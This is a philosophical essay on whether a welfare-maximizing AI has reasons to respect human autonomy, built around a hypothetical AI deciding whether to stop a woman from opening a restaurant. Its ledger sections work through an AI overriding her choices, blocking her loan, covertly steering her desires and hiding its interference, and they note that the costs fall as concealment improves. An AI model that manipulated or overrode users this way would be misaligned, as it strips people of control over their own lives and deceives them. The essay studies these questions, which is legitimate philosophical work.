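# Consequentialist reasons for a welfare-maximizing AI to respect human autonomy

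## What question does a welfare-maximizing AI face when people choose badly?

A welfare maximizer is an agent that always chooses what it expects to produce the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or some list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. People often make choices that lower their own welfare, such as skipping their medicine or putting their savings into a doomed business. A welfare-maximizing AI would sometimes foresee such a choice and be able to prevent it. It would let the person go ahead only if it expected that to produce more total welfare than stepping in.

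OpenAI rejects a welfare-maximizing design for its own models. Its March 2026 commentary on its published rules for model behavior, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, described benefiting humanity as a goal for the company, not one its models should pursue autonomously, citing respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They warn that such systems can become paternalistic if they treat well-being as a single objective to maximize, as a welfare maximizer does. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold call the general worry the "destination" problem: people who hand themselves over to morally better machines may give up their autonomy, perhaps to constraints so well placed that nobody notices them.

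The maximizer's aim comes from utilitarian ethics. *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, from an online textbook, lists four elements that all utilitarian theories share. Consequentialism is the view that one ought always to promote overall value, and welfarism is the view that an outcome's value depends entirely on the well-being of the individuals in it. Under impartiality, a given amount of well-being counts the same no matter whose it is. Under aggregationism, an outcome's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it.

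Welfarism matters most for freedom. If only welfare has value, a person's liberty counts only as much as it adds to somebody's welfare. Less obviously, impartiality means that the person whose life is at stake gets no extra weight in the sum. The AI treats her opinion about what is good for her as evidence, and may find it weak.

Autonomy means directing one's own life by one's own values and choices, with real options and without coercion or manipulation. People can lack it in different ways. Someone offered only one job exercises little autonomy by accepting it, however clearly she thinks. An addicted smoker has the option of quitting but cannot take it. A third person may have options and self-control but want something only because someone manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) treats the ability to act as part of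 freedom and uses "autonomy" for the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. A wider sense that includes both is more useful here, since a powerful AI could take away either. The same entry distinguishes ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains, from the basic autonomy that most adults have. Young children lack basic autonomy, which invites paternalism towards them.

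### Override, steering and deference

Maya has a secure job and wants to leave it to open a restaurant. A welfare maximizer expects her to regret it.

It could override her by openly preventing or reversing her choice, for example by blocking the loan or canceling the lease. It could steer her, changing what she chooses through persuasion, framing or shaping her desires, without blocking any option. For example, it might quote the failure rate of new restaurants but never the survival rate, and show her stories about bankrupt chefs every evening. Or it could defer to her by telling her what it expects, offering to help with the business plan, and accepting her refusal.

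The difference between override and steering follows the philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between coercion and manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Raz as writing that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions but leaves their options alone. Steering is broader than manipulation because it includes some influences that few people would condemn, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. If the AI steers Maya well, she will believe that she changed her own mind. This experience of acting by one's own choice is called felt autonomy, and a person can have it even when someone else steered the choice.

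It is hard to say where honest advice ends and steering begins. The AI must choose some order and wording for any forecast it gives Maya, and philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms make an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes the argument, made by some defenders of such influence, that deliberate framing is harmless because framing is unavoidable. Its counterexample is a man on a packed subway car who cannot help bumping people, and who uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. For Maya, the practical test is whether the AI stops trying to influence her once she says no, as a deferring AI would.

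Override and steering both become paternalism when the AI interferes with Maya's choice for her own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or otherwise promote their good. The "only" in the third condition fits a welfare maximizer badly because the AI counts everyone's welfare, so its reasons for stopping Maya will usually include gains to her family, her creditors and the people who would have eaten there, as well as to Maya herself.

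Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes when people choose means that will defeat their own ends. A strong paternalist also corrects the ends themselves. If Maya wants financial security above all and thinks a restaurant will provide it, a weak paternalist would stop her. If she knows the odds and wants the restaurant anyway, only a strong paternalist would stop her. A welfare maximizer has no principled reason to stop at weak paternalism, unless it takes welfare to be getting what one wants.

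### The rule it would have to justify

The best-known rule against paternalism is the harm principle, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may use power over a competent adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, is a reason to argue, persuade and plead, but never a sufficient reason to compel.

Mill's harm principle most firmly protects self-regarding choices, which mainly affect the person who makes them. Although Mill uses the language of sovereignty, he declines to argue from "abstract right" and makes utility "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions", so long as it covers the permanent interests of human beings who can improve. He thinks people gain more by letting one another live as each sees fit than by forcing each to live as the rest see fit. Mill and the welfare maximizer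 therefore both judge the harm principle by its utility, but whether it meets that standard remains open.

In an older article also titled *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin gives reasons to think that utilitarianism cannot support a ban on interference as close to absolute as Mill's. The effect of interference on total welfare varies from case to case, but a near-absolute ban rules it out in almost all of them. If interference does even a little more good than harm in some identifiable class of cases, a welfare maximizer needs a further reason not to interfere there.

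Mill exempts children from his rule and, in an ugly passage, also exempts whole societies that he calls "backward", for which he defends despotism as a means of improvement. An AI far wiser than humans would still need a different argument to exempt all of humanity. Mill's exemption depends on whether people can improve through free and equal discussion, and Maya is no less able to do that when her ruler is wiser.

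Mill's permission to persuade is the weaker point. He counted the "moral coercion of public opinion" as a form of compulsion, but he assumed that the persuaders would be human. An AI that could talk almost anyone out of almost anything might fully comply with the harm principle and still decide how everybody lives.

### Why the reason to interfere never goes away

A welfare maximizer's aim gives it a standing reason to meddle, whereas a human busybody meddles now and then, out of irritation or affection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips). Carlsmith pictures the world as divided into regions that properly belong to different people, such as their homes, money, bodies, and free time. Some preferences concern the borders between these regions, such as a preference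 that nobody steals or trespasses, while meddling preferences concern what other people do within their own regions.

Carlsmith deliberately uses small examples. Jim watches trashy television while drunk, though he would get more pleasure from Mozart, and Maria is a little obsessive about collecting stamps. A liberal who disapproves of these hobbies leaves them alone, because they break no law and hurt no one. A utilitarian, at least in theory, sees wasted welfare. The trouble comes from having any axiology, meaning a way of ranking whole worlds as better or worse. Such a ranking covers every region of those worlds, so, in Carlsmith's phrase, "axiology is no respecter of boundaries". One could build a ranking based only on whether people respect the boundaries, but Carlsmith finds this rare in practice, and total welfare is not such a ranking, because what Maya does with her own savings still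 changes the total.

Robert Nozick made a related point about distributive justice in 1974. In his example, retold in a guide to his work (Essential Scholars, 2023), basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch a favorite player. The payments change whatever distribution of money existed before, and anyone who wants to preserve it must forbid the payments or keep reversing them. Nozick concluded that keeping to a pattern or end-state requires "continuous interference with people's lives". Maximizing total welfare is this kind of goal, because free people will keep making choices that fall short of the best available outcome, and each one gives the maximizer another reason to intervene.

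(Carlsmith goes much further. With enough power, a utilitarian might prefer to turn human bodies into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. The case for meddling does not depend on that. It arises even for an AI that wants the people who now exist to have good lives.)

For a welfare maximizer, only stronger reasons of welfare can outweigh a reason to interfere, so its question differs from the more familiar one about rights. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates two arguments that liberals use against paternalism. The first is that a policy of allowing paternalism has worse results over time than a policy of never allowing it. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whether or not the results are bad. Someone who believes in that right could accept the AI's whole forecast for Maya and still condemn the interference.

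Carlsmith's own defense of tolerance is closer to the argument from rights, since it gives other people's preferences some weight in themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly insist that users must authorize the goals an AI pursues for them. A welfare maximizer can accept neither as a starting point. In Maya's case, it weighs only the effects her refusal may have on welfare.

### The ledger

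The comparison needs only five quantities, all expected amounts of welfare in the same unit, measured against what would happen if the AI deferred. The AI interferes when G + E exceeds A + C + S. The values for Maya are invented.

| Entry | What it measures | Maya, less capable AI | Maya, more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | Expected gain to the person from a better outcome | 1 | 1 |
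| E | Gain to others | 0 | 0 |
| A | Welfare lost with self-direction | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | Cost of enforcement and resentment | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| S | Wider loss of trust and security | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G + E against A + C + S | | 1 against 1.2 | 1 against 0.85 |
| Result | | Leaves her alone | Interferes |

G already includes the chance that Maya is right. Suppose the restaurant has an 80 percent chance of failing, which would lower her welfare by 1.5 units, and a 20 percent chance of succeeding, which would raise it by 1. The expected gain from stopping her is then 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. E is zero because in this example her choice affects only her. It would not be zero if she had children who depended on her salary.

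The losses A, C and S are easy to confuse. A is what Maya loses by no longer directing this part of her life, whether or not she finds out. C includes her anger, which she feels only if she finds out, and the resources the AI uses to stop her. S is the loss to other people who learn what happened to Maya and start to wonder about their own plans. Steering and override will generally differ in all three, so an AI with several methods available would calculate (G + E) − (A + C + S) for each and choose the method with the largest result, deferring to Maya if none is positive.

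Maya's prospects, her desire for the restaurant, and the value to her of running her own life are the same in both columns of the table. The only difference is that the AI can stop her more easily. With the other values fixed, the AI leaves her free until C drops below 0.2. If C fell to 0.05, A would have to exceed 0.45 to protect her. If C and S both fell to zero, A alone would have to outweigh 1, and it is only 0.3.

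Mill used reasons of this kind. He wrote that even where conduct affects other people, society should sometimes hold back, because a person will act better when left alone or because control would produce greater evils than it prevents. If the person does act better alone, G shrinks or turns negative. The evils of control belong under C and S. Mill also observed that hardly anything except "want of power" restrains people from imposing their opinions on others, and a very capable AI would not lack power. But greater capability need not push all five entries toward interference. The following sections cover how each entry changes with capability.

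## Does running one's own life make people happier?

In the ledger, A stands for what Maya loses by no longer directing this part of her life. If people are happier for making their own decisions, bad ones included, A might be large enough to protect her even from an AI that is right about restaurants. The best-known argument for this comes from the third chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill reasons roughly as follows:

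1. Judgment, foresight and self-control grow only when people use them.
2. People use them when they choose for themselves, and hardly at all when they follow a choice someone else has made.
3. Having these powers and exercising them is a main source of happiness.
4. So anyone who decides for another person costs her the practice as well as the decision, and may leave her worse off even if the decision was better than her own would have been.

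Mill compares the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve "only by being used". A person who picks her own plan of life needs observation to see her situation, judgment to foresee what will happen, activity to gather what she needs to know, discrimination to decide, and firmness and self-control to stick to the decision. Someone who lets others pick it needs only the "ape-like" power of imitation. Maya has to find out what rents are, estimate how many people eat out on a winter weeknight, choose between two sites, and keep going through a bad first month. She misses most of this if the AI blocks her loan, and all of it if the AI steers her off the idea at the start. Steering also leaves her no refusal to fight. Mill thought that resisting a restraint could at least build some force of character, whereas a restraint that people accept "dulls and blunts the whole nature".

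This argument looks promising against a wise AI because it does not depend on the adviser being wrong. Mill objected to simply following custom, partly because the experience behind a custom may be narrow or misread, or may be sound but not suit the particular person. A capable AI would have far wider experience than any village and could fit its guidance to Maya, so these objections would mostly not apply. But Mill adds that following even a good and suitable custom merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop a person, and that would be just as true of perfect guidance.

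The weakest step in Mill's argument is the one from developed powers to happiness. Mill says that people who never follow their own nature lose the capacity for strong wishes and "native pleasures", and that a person who develops her individuality becomes more valuable to herself. These are psychological claims that need evidence, but he supports them mostly with vivid description. He also admits that someone might guide a person along a good path and keep him out of harm's way without his using any of these powers. Mill then asks what such a person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be, not whether he would be less happy. Such worth matters to a welfare maximizer only if it is part of welfare, which is the next section's question.

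### What people report

Most of the evidence comes from self-determination theory, a psychological theory developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling cared for and connected). Autonomy here means feeling that one acts willingly and endorses what one does, which this report calls felt autonomy. It doesn't require independence, so a patient who gladly follows her doctor's advice can have plenty of it.

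*Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation, Well-Being* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) combined 881 independent samples with 443,556 people. It examined autonomy support, the ways a parent, teacher or boss encourages self-direction: taking the other person's point of view, offering choices, giving reasons, and making little use of rewards and punishments. The samples covered many outcomes, and only 44 of them, with 17,083 people, concerned the link between autonomy support and satisfaction with life.

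Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2017), in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, studied the feeling of running one's own life in 22 samples from the United States and 14 from East Asia. They counted people as happy if they were satisfied with their lives and had many pleasant emotions and few unpleasant ones. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, did the same for schoolchildren in many countries.

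| Meta-analysis | Samples or studies | What goes together | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slemp and colleagues | 44 | Autonomy support and life satisfaction | .42 |
| Slemp and colleagues | 57 | Autonomy support and pleasant emotions | .39 |
| Yu and colleagues | 36 | Felt autonomy and well-being | .46 |
| Vite and colleagues | 74 | Felt autonomy and well-being, all regions | .37 |
| Vite and colleagues | 14 | The same, East Asia | .45 |
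| Vite and colleagues | 13 | The same, United States and Canada | .27 |

A correlation of 1 means that two things rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. These values are high for psychology. Squaring .46 gives about .21, so differences in felt autonomy are associated with about a fifth of the variation in well-being among the people Yu and colleagues covered.

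Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the United States and East Asia in the link between autonomy and well-being, and among schoolchildren the link was stronger in East Asia. This counts against critics who regard autonomy as a Western taste that Western psychologists have mistaken for a human need. Vite and colleagues suggest that people respond more to autonomy where daily life supplies less of it. If so, each remaining freedom would matter more as an AI took over more of people's lives. But they also suggest that people whose autonomy is constantly frustrated may become less sensitive to further frustration, so a population under an AI's care might get used to having less autonomy. Felt autonomy seemed, however, to protect North American children most against depression, anxiety and other forms of ill-being. Because 73 percent of the Asian research came from China,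 the evidence better supports the link's existence in many places than its size in any of them.

None of this establishes that autonomy makes people happy. Cheerful people may feel freer because they are cheerful. Money, good health or a kind family could produce both feelings, and a person who fills in both questionnaires on a bad day will tend to give lower scores on both. Vite and colleagues say that their results are not causal, and where they drew on experiments, they used the correlations from before the intervention. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. Slemp and colleagues found their literature fairly robust to publication bias overall, but some of their correlations between autonomy support and people's motivation and felt needs shrank as more time passed between the measurements.

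It is also hard to separate autonomy from being treated well in general. In Slemp and colleagues' samples, life satisfaction correlated at least as strongly with support for competence (.46) and relatedness (.50) as with support for autonomy, although those two figures rest on only three and six samples. Bosses who let people decide things often also care about them. An AI that took decisions away from Maya, but was warm, encouraging and extremely helpful, might make up for a good part of what she lost.

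This literature offers little evidence on Mill's first premise, that people's powers grow through use. The closest measure is performance at school, at work and in sport, and Slemp and colleagues found that it correlated with autonomy support at only .19. Exam results are also a poor measure of the judgment and self-control Mill had in mind.

### The nursing-home experiments

To find out whether control makes people happier, researchers have to give people more of it and see what happens. The most famous experiments took place in nursing homes, where staff make many decisions for residents and an experimenter can easily let residents make some of them instead.

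Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, compared two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On the fourth floor, the administrator emphasized the residents' responsibility for themselves. They could make some choices, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator emphasized the staff's responsibility, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants. Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active and had a greater sense of well-being than those on the second floor. Among the 45 people with happiness ratings in the World Database of Happiness entry, *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second.

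The evidence for this well-known result is thin. The experimenters randomly assigned treatments to floors rather than to individual residents, so each treatment had only one floor. A nicer nurse or better light on the fourth floor could have produced the whole difference, and adding more residents on the same two floors would not have ruled this out. The database also lists 51 percent non-response. The treatment combined a talk, some choices and a plant, so nobody can tell how much the choices contributed. It is even possible that the fourth floor gained little and that hearing "the staff are responsible for you" depressed residents on the second.

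The study became famous for its follow-up eighteen months later, when seven of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, against 13 of 44 in the comparison group. The published analysis gave this difference a z-score of 3.14, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. A year later, a correction reduced the score to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant", as Hall recounts in *Hotels and houseplants*. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014), writing to a mailing list for psychology teachers, put the corrected probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 8 percent. Death rates of 15 and 30 percent in a group of 91 are compatible with a large benefit or with none, so Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. The same uncertainty means that an AI should not assume that autonomy halves the death rate.

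Richard Schulz's 1976 experiment, *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged*, is less favorable to Mill. Schulz assigned 40 residents of a retirement home individually to four groups. One group decided when a student would visit and for how long. A second had visits on the same kind of schedule and knew about them in advance, but didn't choose them. The other two had unannounced visits or none. The residents who controlled the visits did better than those with unannounced visits or none, but no better than those who merely knew when to expect them. The benefit may therefore have come from predictability rather than control, and a capable AI could make life very predictable. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up later, the groups that had benefited had declined sharply after the visits stopped, while the others had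 not.

Later work has not settled the matter. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* pooled eight studies and found a correlation of −.16 between residents' experience of being controlled and their well-being. The correlation was −.28 for psychological well-being and about zero for physical well-being, which is one more reason to doubt the claim about mortality. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) describes a reform that made nursing homes more homelike and more responsive to residents' wishes. Adverse health events fell afterward, but the reform also changed the buildings and routines. *An intervention targeting fundamental values among caregivers at residential facilities* (Roos, Silén and colleagues, 2016) used a stronger design, randomly assigning care units at 12 Swedish facilities. However, it tested training for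 caregivers in dignity and well-being, so even a clear benefit would not show how much choosing itself helps.

All these experiments gave small freedoms to old people who had very few. None took decisions about career or marriage away from healthy adults, and an ethics board probably wouldn't approve one that did. There is therefore almost no causal evidence about choices like Maya's. It seems likely that being bossed around makes people less happy, but we can only guess by how much.

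### What a capable AI could replace

The questionnaires measure feelings. The scales that Yu and colleagues list include items such as "My choices are based on my true interests and values" and "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake". If the AI steered Maya so well that she came to think restaurants were never really for her, she could still sincerely agree with both statements. Vite and colleagues excluded studies that measured only opportunities for choice, because the theory does not equate autonomy with having options.

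*Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings* notes that people can experience autonomy while they depend on others for help. This is benign because the resident decides and the staff carry out her decision. If an AI steers Maya, she may feel just as free even though she is carrying out the AI's decision.

Slemp and colleagues count several behaviors as autonomy support, including offering options, giving a meaningful reason, acknowledging feelings, avoiding words like "must" and "should", and letting people decide how to carry something out. An AI could use all of these to steer people toward an outcome it had already chosen. So the research gives a welfare-maximizing AI a fair reason to avoid overriding people's choices, because people notice and resent it, but much less reason to avoid steering them.

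The usual reply is that Maya might find out. She would then doubt this decision and perhaps every other one she had made since the AI arrived, which could do far more harm than one blocked loan. This harm is real, but it belongs under C and S rather than A, and it shrinks as the AI gets better at hiding what it does.

Mill's point about practice applies regardless of what Maya feels, because she can believe she is choosing and still get no better at it. The AI's best response is to let her practice on something harmless. If judgment strengthens with use, like a muscle, it should not matter whether the decisions she practices on are useful. The AI could leave her many small decisions, or give her a very realistic restaurant simulator, and take over only the few decisions that could ruin her.

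How well this works depends on whether skill transfers from small decisions to large ones, which none of the evidence above tests. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because Mill's list ends with firmness and self-control, and a person can hardly practice holding firm when nothing tempts her to give up. Keeping calm is easier in a simulator than with one's own savings at stake. An AI could make her believe the stakes were real, but that would be a larger deception, and discovering it would be worse for her.

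Another difficulty for Mill is that much of the value of practice comes from improving later decisions, so practice is worth less if the AI will make those decisions. Suppose running the restaurant would improve Maya's judgment enough to make each of her next ten big decisions go better by 0.05 units. If she makes all ten herself, the practice is worth 0.5 units. If the AI will make eight of them, it is worth 0.1. If the AI will always decide for her, it is worth only whatever pleasure she takes in being good at deciding.

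But this calculation is partly circular, because the AI determines how many of those decisions she will make. Each time it decides for her, her judgment weakens, so it forecasts a larger gain from deciding for her again. An AI that looked at one decision at a time could take over her whole life this way, with each step justified by an incompetence it had caused. A competent maximizer would compare whole courses of life instead. It might still prefer the one in which it makes the decisions, provided its help is good and never stops. If the help might fail, or if someone might switch the AI off, dependence puts her welfare at risk. Schulz's residents declined after the visits ended, which is weak evidence of this risk, since losing a visitor is different from losing the ability to run one's life.

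Achievement raises a similar problem. Maya would presumably take more pride in her restaurant if she believed it could have failed, but an AI could give her that belief while secretly guaranteeing the restaurant's success. Someone might think she has still missed something, however proud she feels. That may be right, but it treats real achievement as part of a good life regardless of how it feels, so it is no longer a claim about happiness.

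### How large is A?

We can use the correlations to roughly check the value of 0.3 assigned to A in the ledger. Only to fix the scale, we assume that one unit is one standard deviation of well-being for one year. One standard deviation is about the gap between an average person and someone happier than 84 percent of people. If the whole correlation of .46 were causal, an override would have to lower Maya's felt autonomy by about 0.65 standard deviations for a year to reduce her well-being by 0.3 units. If only half were causal, the drop would have to be 1.3 standard deviations. To reach the 0.45 units that would protect her from the more capable AI, the drop would have to be about one standard deviation if the whole correlation were causal, or two if only half were.

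That is a lot for one blocked loan, even a loan for something she badly wants. A figure of 0.1 to 0.2, including lost practice, seems more realistic for a single open override of an adult who otherwise runs her own life. If the AI steers her and she never discovers it, only the lost practice counts, and that may be close to zero if the AI plans to stay. These figures are guesses based on a correlation, and a higher one would make sense if Maya would grieve for years over her restaurant.

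A grows much faster when the AI controls more parts of a person's life. An AI that openly managed Maya's work, money, friendships and evenings might lower her felt autonomy by two standard deviations, and she would then lose between about 0.5 and 0.9 units every year while this continued. The studies cover people with ordinary amounts of freedom, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond them. The hundredth override may therefore do more harm than the first, and a maximizer that interfered at all would do best to do so only in a few grave decisions.

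A welfare-maximizing AI should usually let people make the decisions that come up often, teach them something and can be undone, such as how to spend a weekend, whom to date or which first job to take. Correcting these decisions gains little, and people benefit from the practice. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, a review of 41 studies, found that residents wanted a say in when they got up, what they wore and what they ate, and an AI could grant all of that with almost no loss of welfare. Residents also wanted a say in far-reaching decisions, but the gain from correcting those can be large, and this evidence gives an AI little reason to leave them to residents.

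Maya's restaurant is one of those, but the AI can partly control how far-reaching it is. With A at 0.15 and the more capable AI's C and S unchanged, A + C + S is 0.7. G is 1, which is still higher, so the AI would not let her open. If the AI helped her start with a smaller loan, so that she would lose 1 unit instead of 1.5 if the restaurant failed, G would fall to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. That is less than 0.7, so the AI would let her open.

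## Is self-direction itself part of a good life?

Mill asked what a person guided safely through life would be worth as a human being. One possible answer is that her life would go worse for her, even if she enjoyed it and never learned about the guidance. Autonomy would then have constitutive value, meaning it is part of welfare regardless of its effects. This would matter a lot for the ledger, because most of the losses described so far shrink when an AI hides what it does. If autonomy is part of welfare, Maya is worse off for losing it even when she never notices, and the AI has to count that loss under A.

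Theories of welfare disagree about this, and an AI that maximizes welfare has to rely on at least one of them.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. They can accept that autonomy is useful and even enjoyable to exercise. But as Darwall points out in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006), all the value then comes from the pleasure, and it makes no difference that autonomy produced it. If the AI steered Maya into an equally pleasant life, a hedonist would have to say that she had lost nothing.

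Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the standard test of hedonism. You would float in a tank while scientists stimulated your brain to give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would believe they were really happening. Nozick thought people would have good reasons to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. Maya's machine would simulate a restaurant with a line outside every Friday. If that gave her more pleasure than any alternative, a hedonistic AI would have a reason to put her in the tank, and perhaps to do so without telling her.

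People may refuse to enter the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along, with all her friends, might prefer to stay. The machine also takes away several things at once, which is a bigger problem for the present question. Nobody in the tank has real customers or real friends, so a person who refuses to get in may care about truth or company and not about autonomy.

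A better test would keep everything real except the self-direction. Suppose Maya cooks real food for real people, and the restaurant does well, but the AI arranged which ideas occurred to her and when, so every important decision was really the AI's. Many people would probably still feel that something was missing from her life. But the feeling seems weaker than in the tank case, and the example is no argument against a hedonist who doesn't share it.

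### What people will pay to decide

Desire theorists think that welfare consists in getting what one wants. The simplest version counts the desires people actually have. Maya wants the restaurant, so stopping her frustrates a desire, but she also wants to be able to pay her rent at sixty, and the AI has to weigh the two. Making the decision herself counts separately if she wants that for its own sake. The value of autonomy then depends partly on an empirical question, how much people want to decide things apart from what their decisions get them.

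In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013; final version in *Econometrica*, 2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured how much people value the right to decide for its own sake. In the first part of their experiment, participants in Zurich played a game in pairs. One player, the principal, began with the right to make a decision about a project that would pay both players. Whoever made the decision picked one of two versions of the project and paid for a level of effort, which set the chance of success. The principal stated the lowest level of effort from the other player, the agent, at which she would hand over the decision. At exactly that level, she should be indifferent between the gamble she would create by keeping the decision and the one the agent would create by taking it.

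In the second part, the same principals put a cash value on each of these gambles, which they saw in random order across all ten rounds without being told where they came from. A principal who cared only about the payoffs should value both gambles in a pair equally, since she had been indifferent between them. If she valued the agent's gamble more, she must have required extra money to give up the decision.

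On average, principals valued the agent's gambles 16.7 percent more than their own. Of the 69 principals, 83 percent put a positive value on deciding. Doubling the stakes roughly doubled that value. Bartling and colleagues also tested other explanations. People who were more averse to losses did not value the decision more, and 91 percent of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves, so a belief that they would roll better can't explain much.

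Surprisingly, principals valued the decision more when the agent's interests were closer to their own, so they apparently weren't just trying to win a conflict. This counts against an AI's expectation that Maya won't mind its taking over because it wants the same things for her as she does.

On a desire theory, this premium is evidence about welfare. Suppose the outcome Maya would get by choosing for herself is worth V to her. At the rate found in Zurich, A would be about 0.167 × V. If C and S were zero, the AI would interfere whenever G was larger than A, so with G at 1, V would have to be more than 6 to protect her. Applying a rate from participants who earned about 75 francs each to Maya's savings and career is a very speculative extrapolation. But if the premium is proportional to the stakes, it protects people who would do nearly as well by themselves as under the AI's management, but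 not those who would do much worse.

People also pay for things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes. Many desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. The premium survives a mild version of this test, because a screen showed principals both gambles side by side and let them change their choices. However, informed desires give the AI a lot of room. Maya can report what she wants, but the AI has to estimate what a better-informed Maya would want, and it may conclude that she would want to keep her job and wouldn't much mind who stopped her. (Actual desires have a different weakness, which is that steering can change them.)

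### Autonomy as an ingredient

On an objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The list usually includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, and many philosophers add autonomy. Mill titled the third chapter of *On Liberty* "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", and Darwall reads him as holding that autonomy is a constituent of happiness. If autonomy is part of well-being, Maya loses some well-being when the AI steers her, even if it steers her perfectly.

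Autonomy might be a separate good that the AI adds to the others, or it might affect how much the others are worth. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, gives an example of the second possibility. Someone who is forced to climb a mountain may show great skill, but the climb is worth less as an accomplishment. Knutzen thinks that free and responsible choice can similarly add to the value of love and the meaning of a life. If so, the loss from steering someone's choices would grow with the value of the goods involved. Suppose the AI steers Maya into keeping a job that would otherwise be worth 5 units to her over the years, and the steering reduces that value by a tenth. She loses 0.5 units. If she barely cared about the job, she would lose almost nothing.

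But Knutzen's theory only partly supports Maya. It treats autonomy in the fullest sense as responding well to the reasons one has, so a person who chooses foolishly has less of it. Maya's choice would therefore have less value if it were foolish, which is when the AI would be most inclined to step in. Knutzen can reply that there are usually many reasonable ways to live, and that a person's particular choices among them give her life its own character. Opening a restaurant is surely one of those ways. The AI can fairly call it risky, but would struggle to show that wanting to cook for a living is a mistake.

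The philosopher L. W. Sumner gives autonomy a different role. He holds that welfare is authentic happiness, meaning that a person is well off if she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. It mustn't rest on false beliefs about her circumstances or on values that someone manipulated her into having. If the AI secretly got Maya to love her office job, her contentment would not meet this condition, so the AI couldn't cite it as proof that she was better off.

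Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds a similar idea into an economic model. A person's welfare is W(x, r, s), where x is what she consumes, r is her rights over her own choices, and s is the surrounding institutions, including whatever protects her from manipulation. Satisfying a desire that someone induced in her doesn't count the same as satisfying one she formed herself. The model is useful for stating this assumption exactly, but Perrier mostly treats the assumption as obvious, and a hedonist would not find it so.

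Sumner's theory gives Maya less protection from an open override. The AI could block her loan, tell her truthfully why, answer all her questions, and leave her values alone. If she later became satisfied with her job anyway, her happiness would be informed and, in Sumner's sense, her own, so an AI that openly overrode people's choices could still do quite well by this standard.

### Handing a decision over

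People happily let doctors choose their drugs and pension funds choose their shares, and few think their lives are worse for it. This is odd if running one's own life is part of a good life. Mikhail Valdman's "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), which *Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists among critiques of autonomy, argues that handing one's decisions to a better manager need not make a life worse. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why handing over decisions about careers and marriage would make a life worse when handing over decisions about pensions does not.

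People have simple reasons to refuse to let someone else choose their spouse or job. They doubt that an expert could know them well enough, or they are fond of the partner and job they already have. The usual explanation is instead that people value deciding for themselves, since most would refuse even if they believed that someone else would choose better. But a woman with two divorces and a string of jobs she hated might sign up with great relief for a service with an excellent record of finding people spouses and work. If she refused and chose badly again, it would be little comfort to her that she had made the choice herself.

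In the Zurich experiment, principals had little reason to worry about what the other person would do, because each set the minimum effort herself and so knew the worst that could happen if she handed the decision over. Most still wanted extra money to give it up, which suggests that people care about deciding as such. But the amount they wanted was fairly modest, as one would expect if they see deciding as one good among others.

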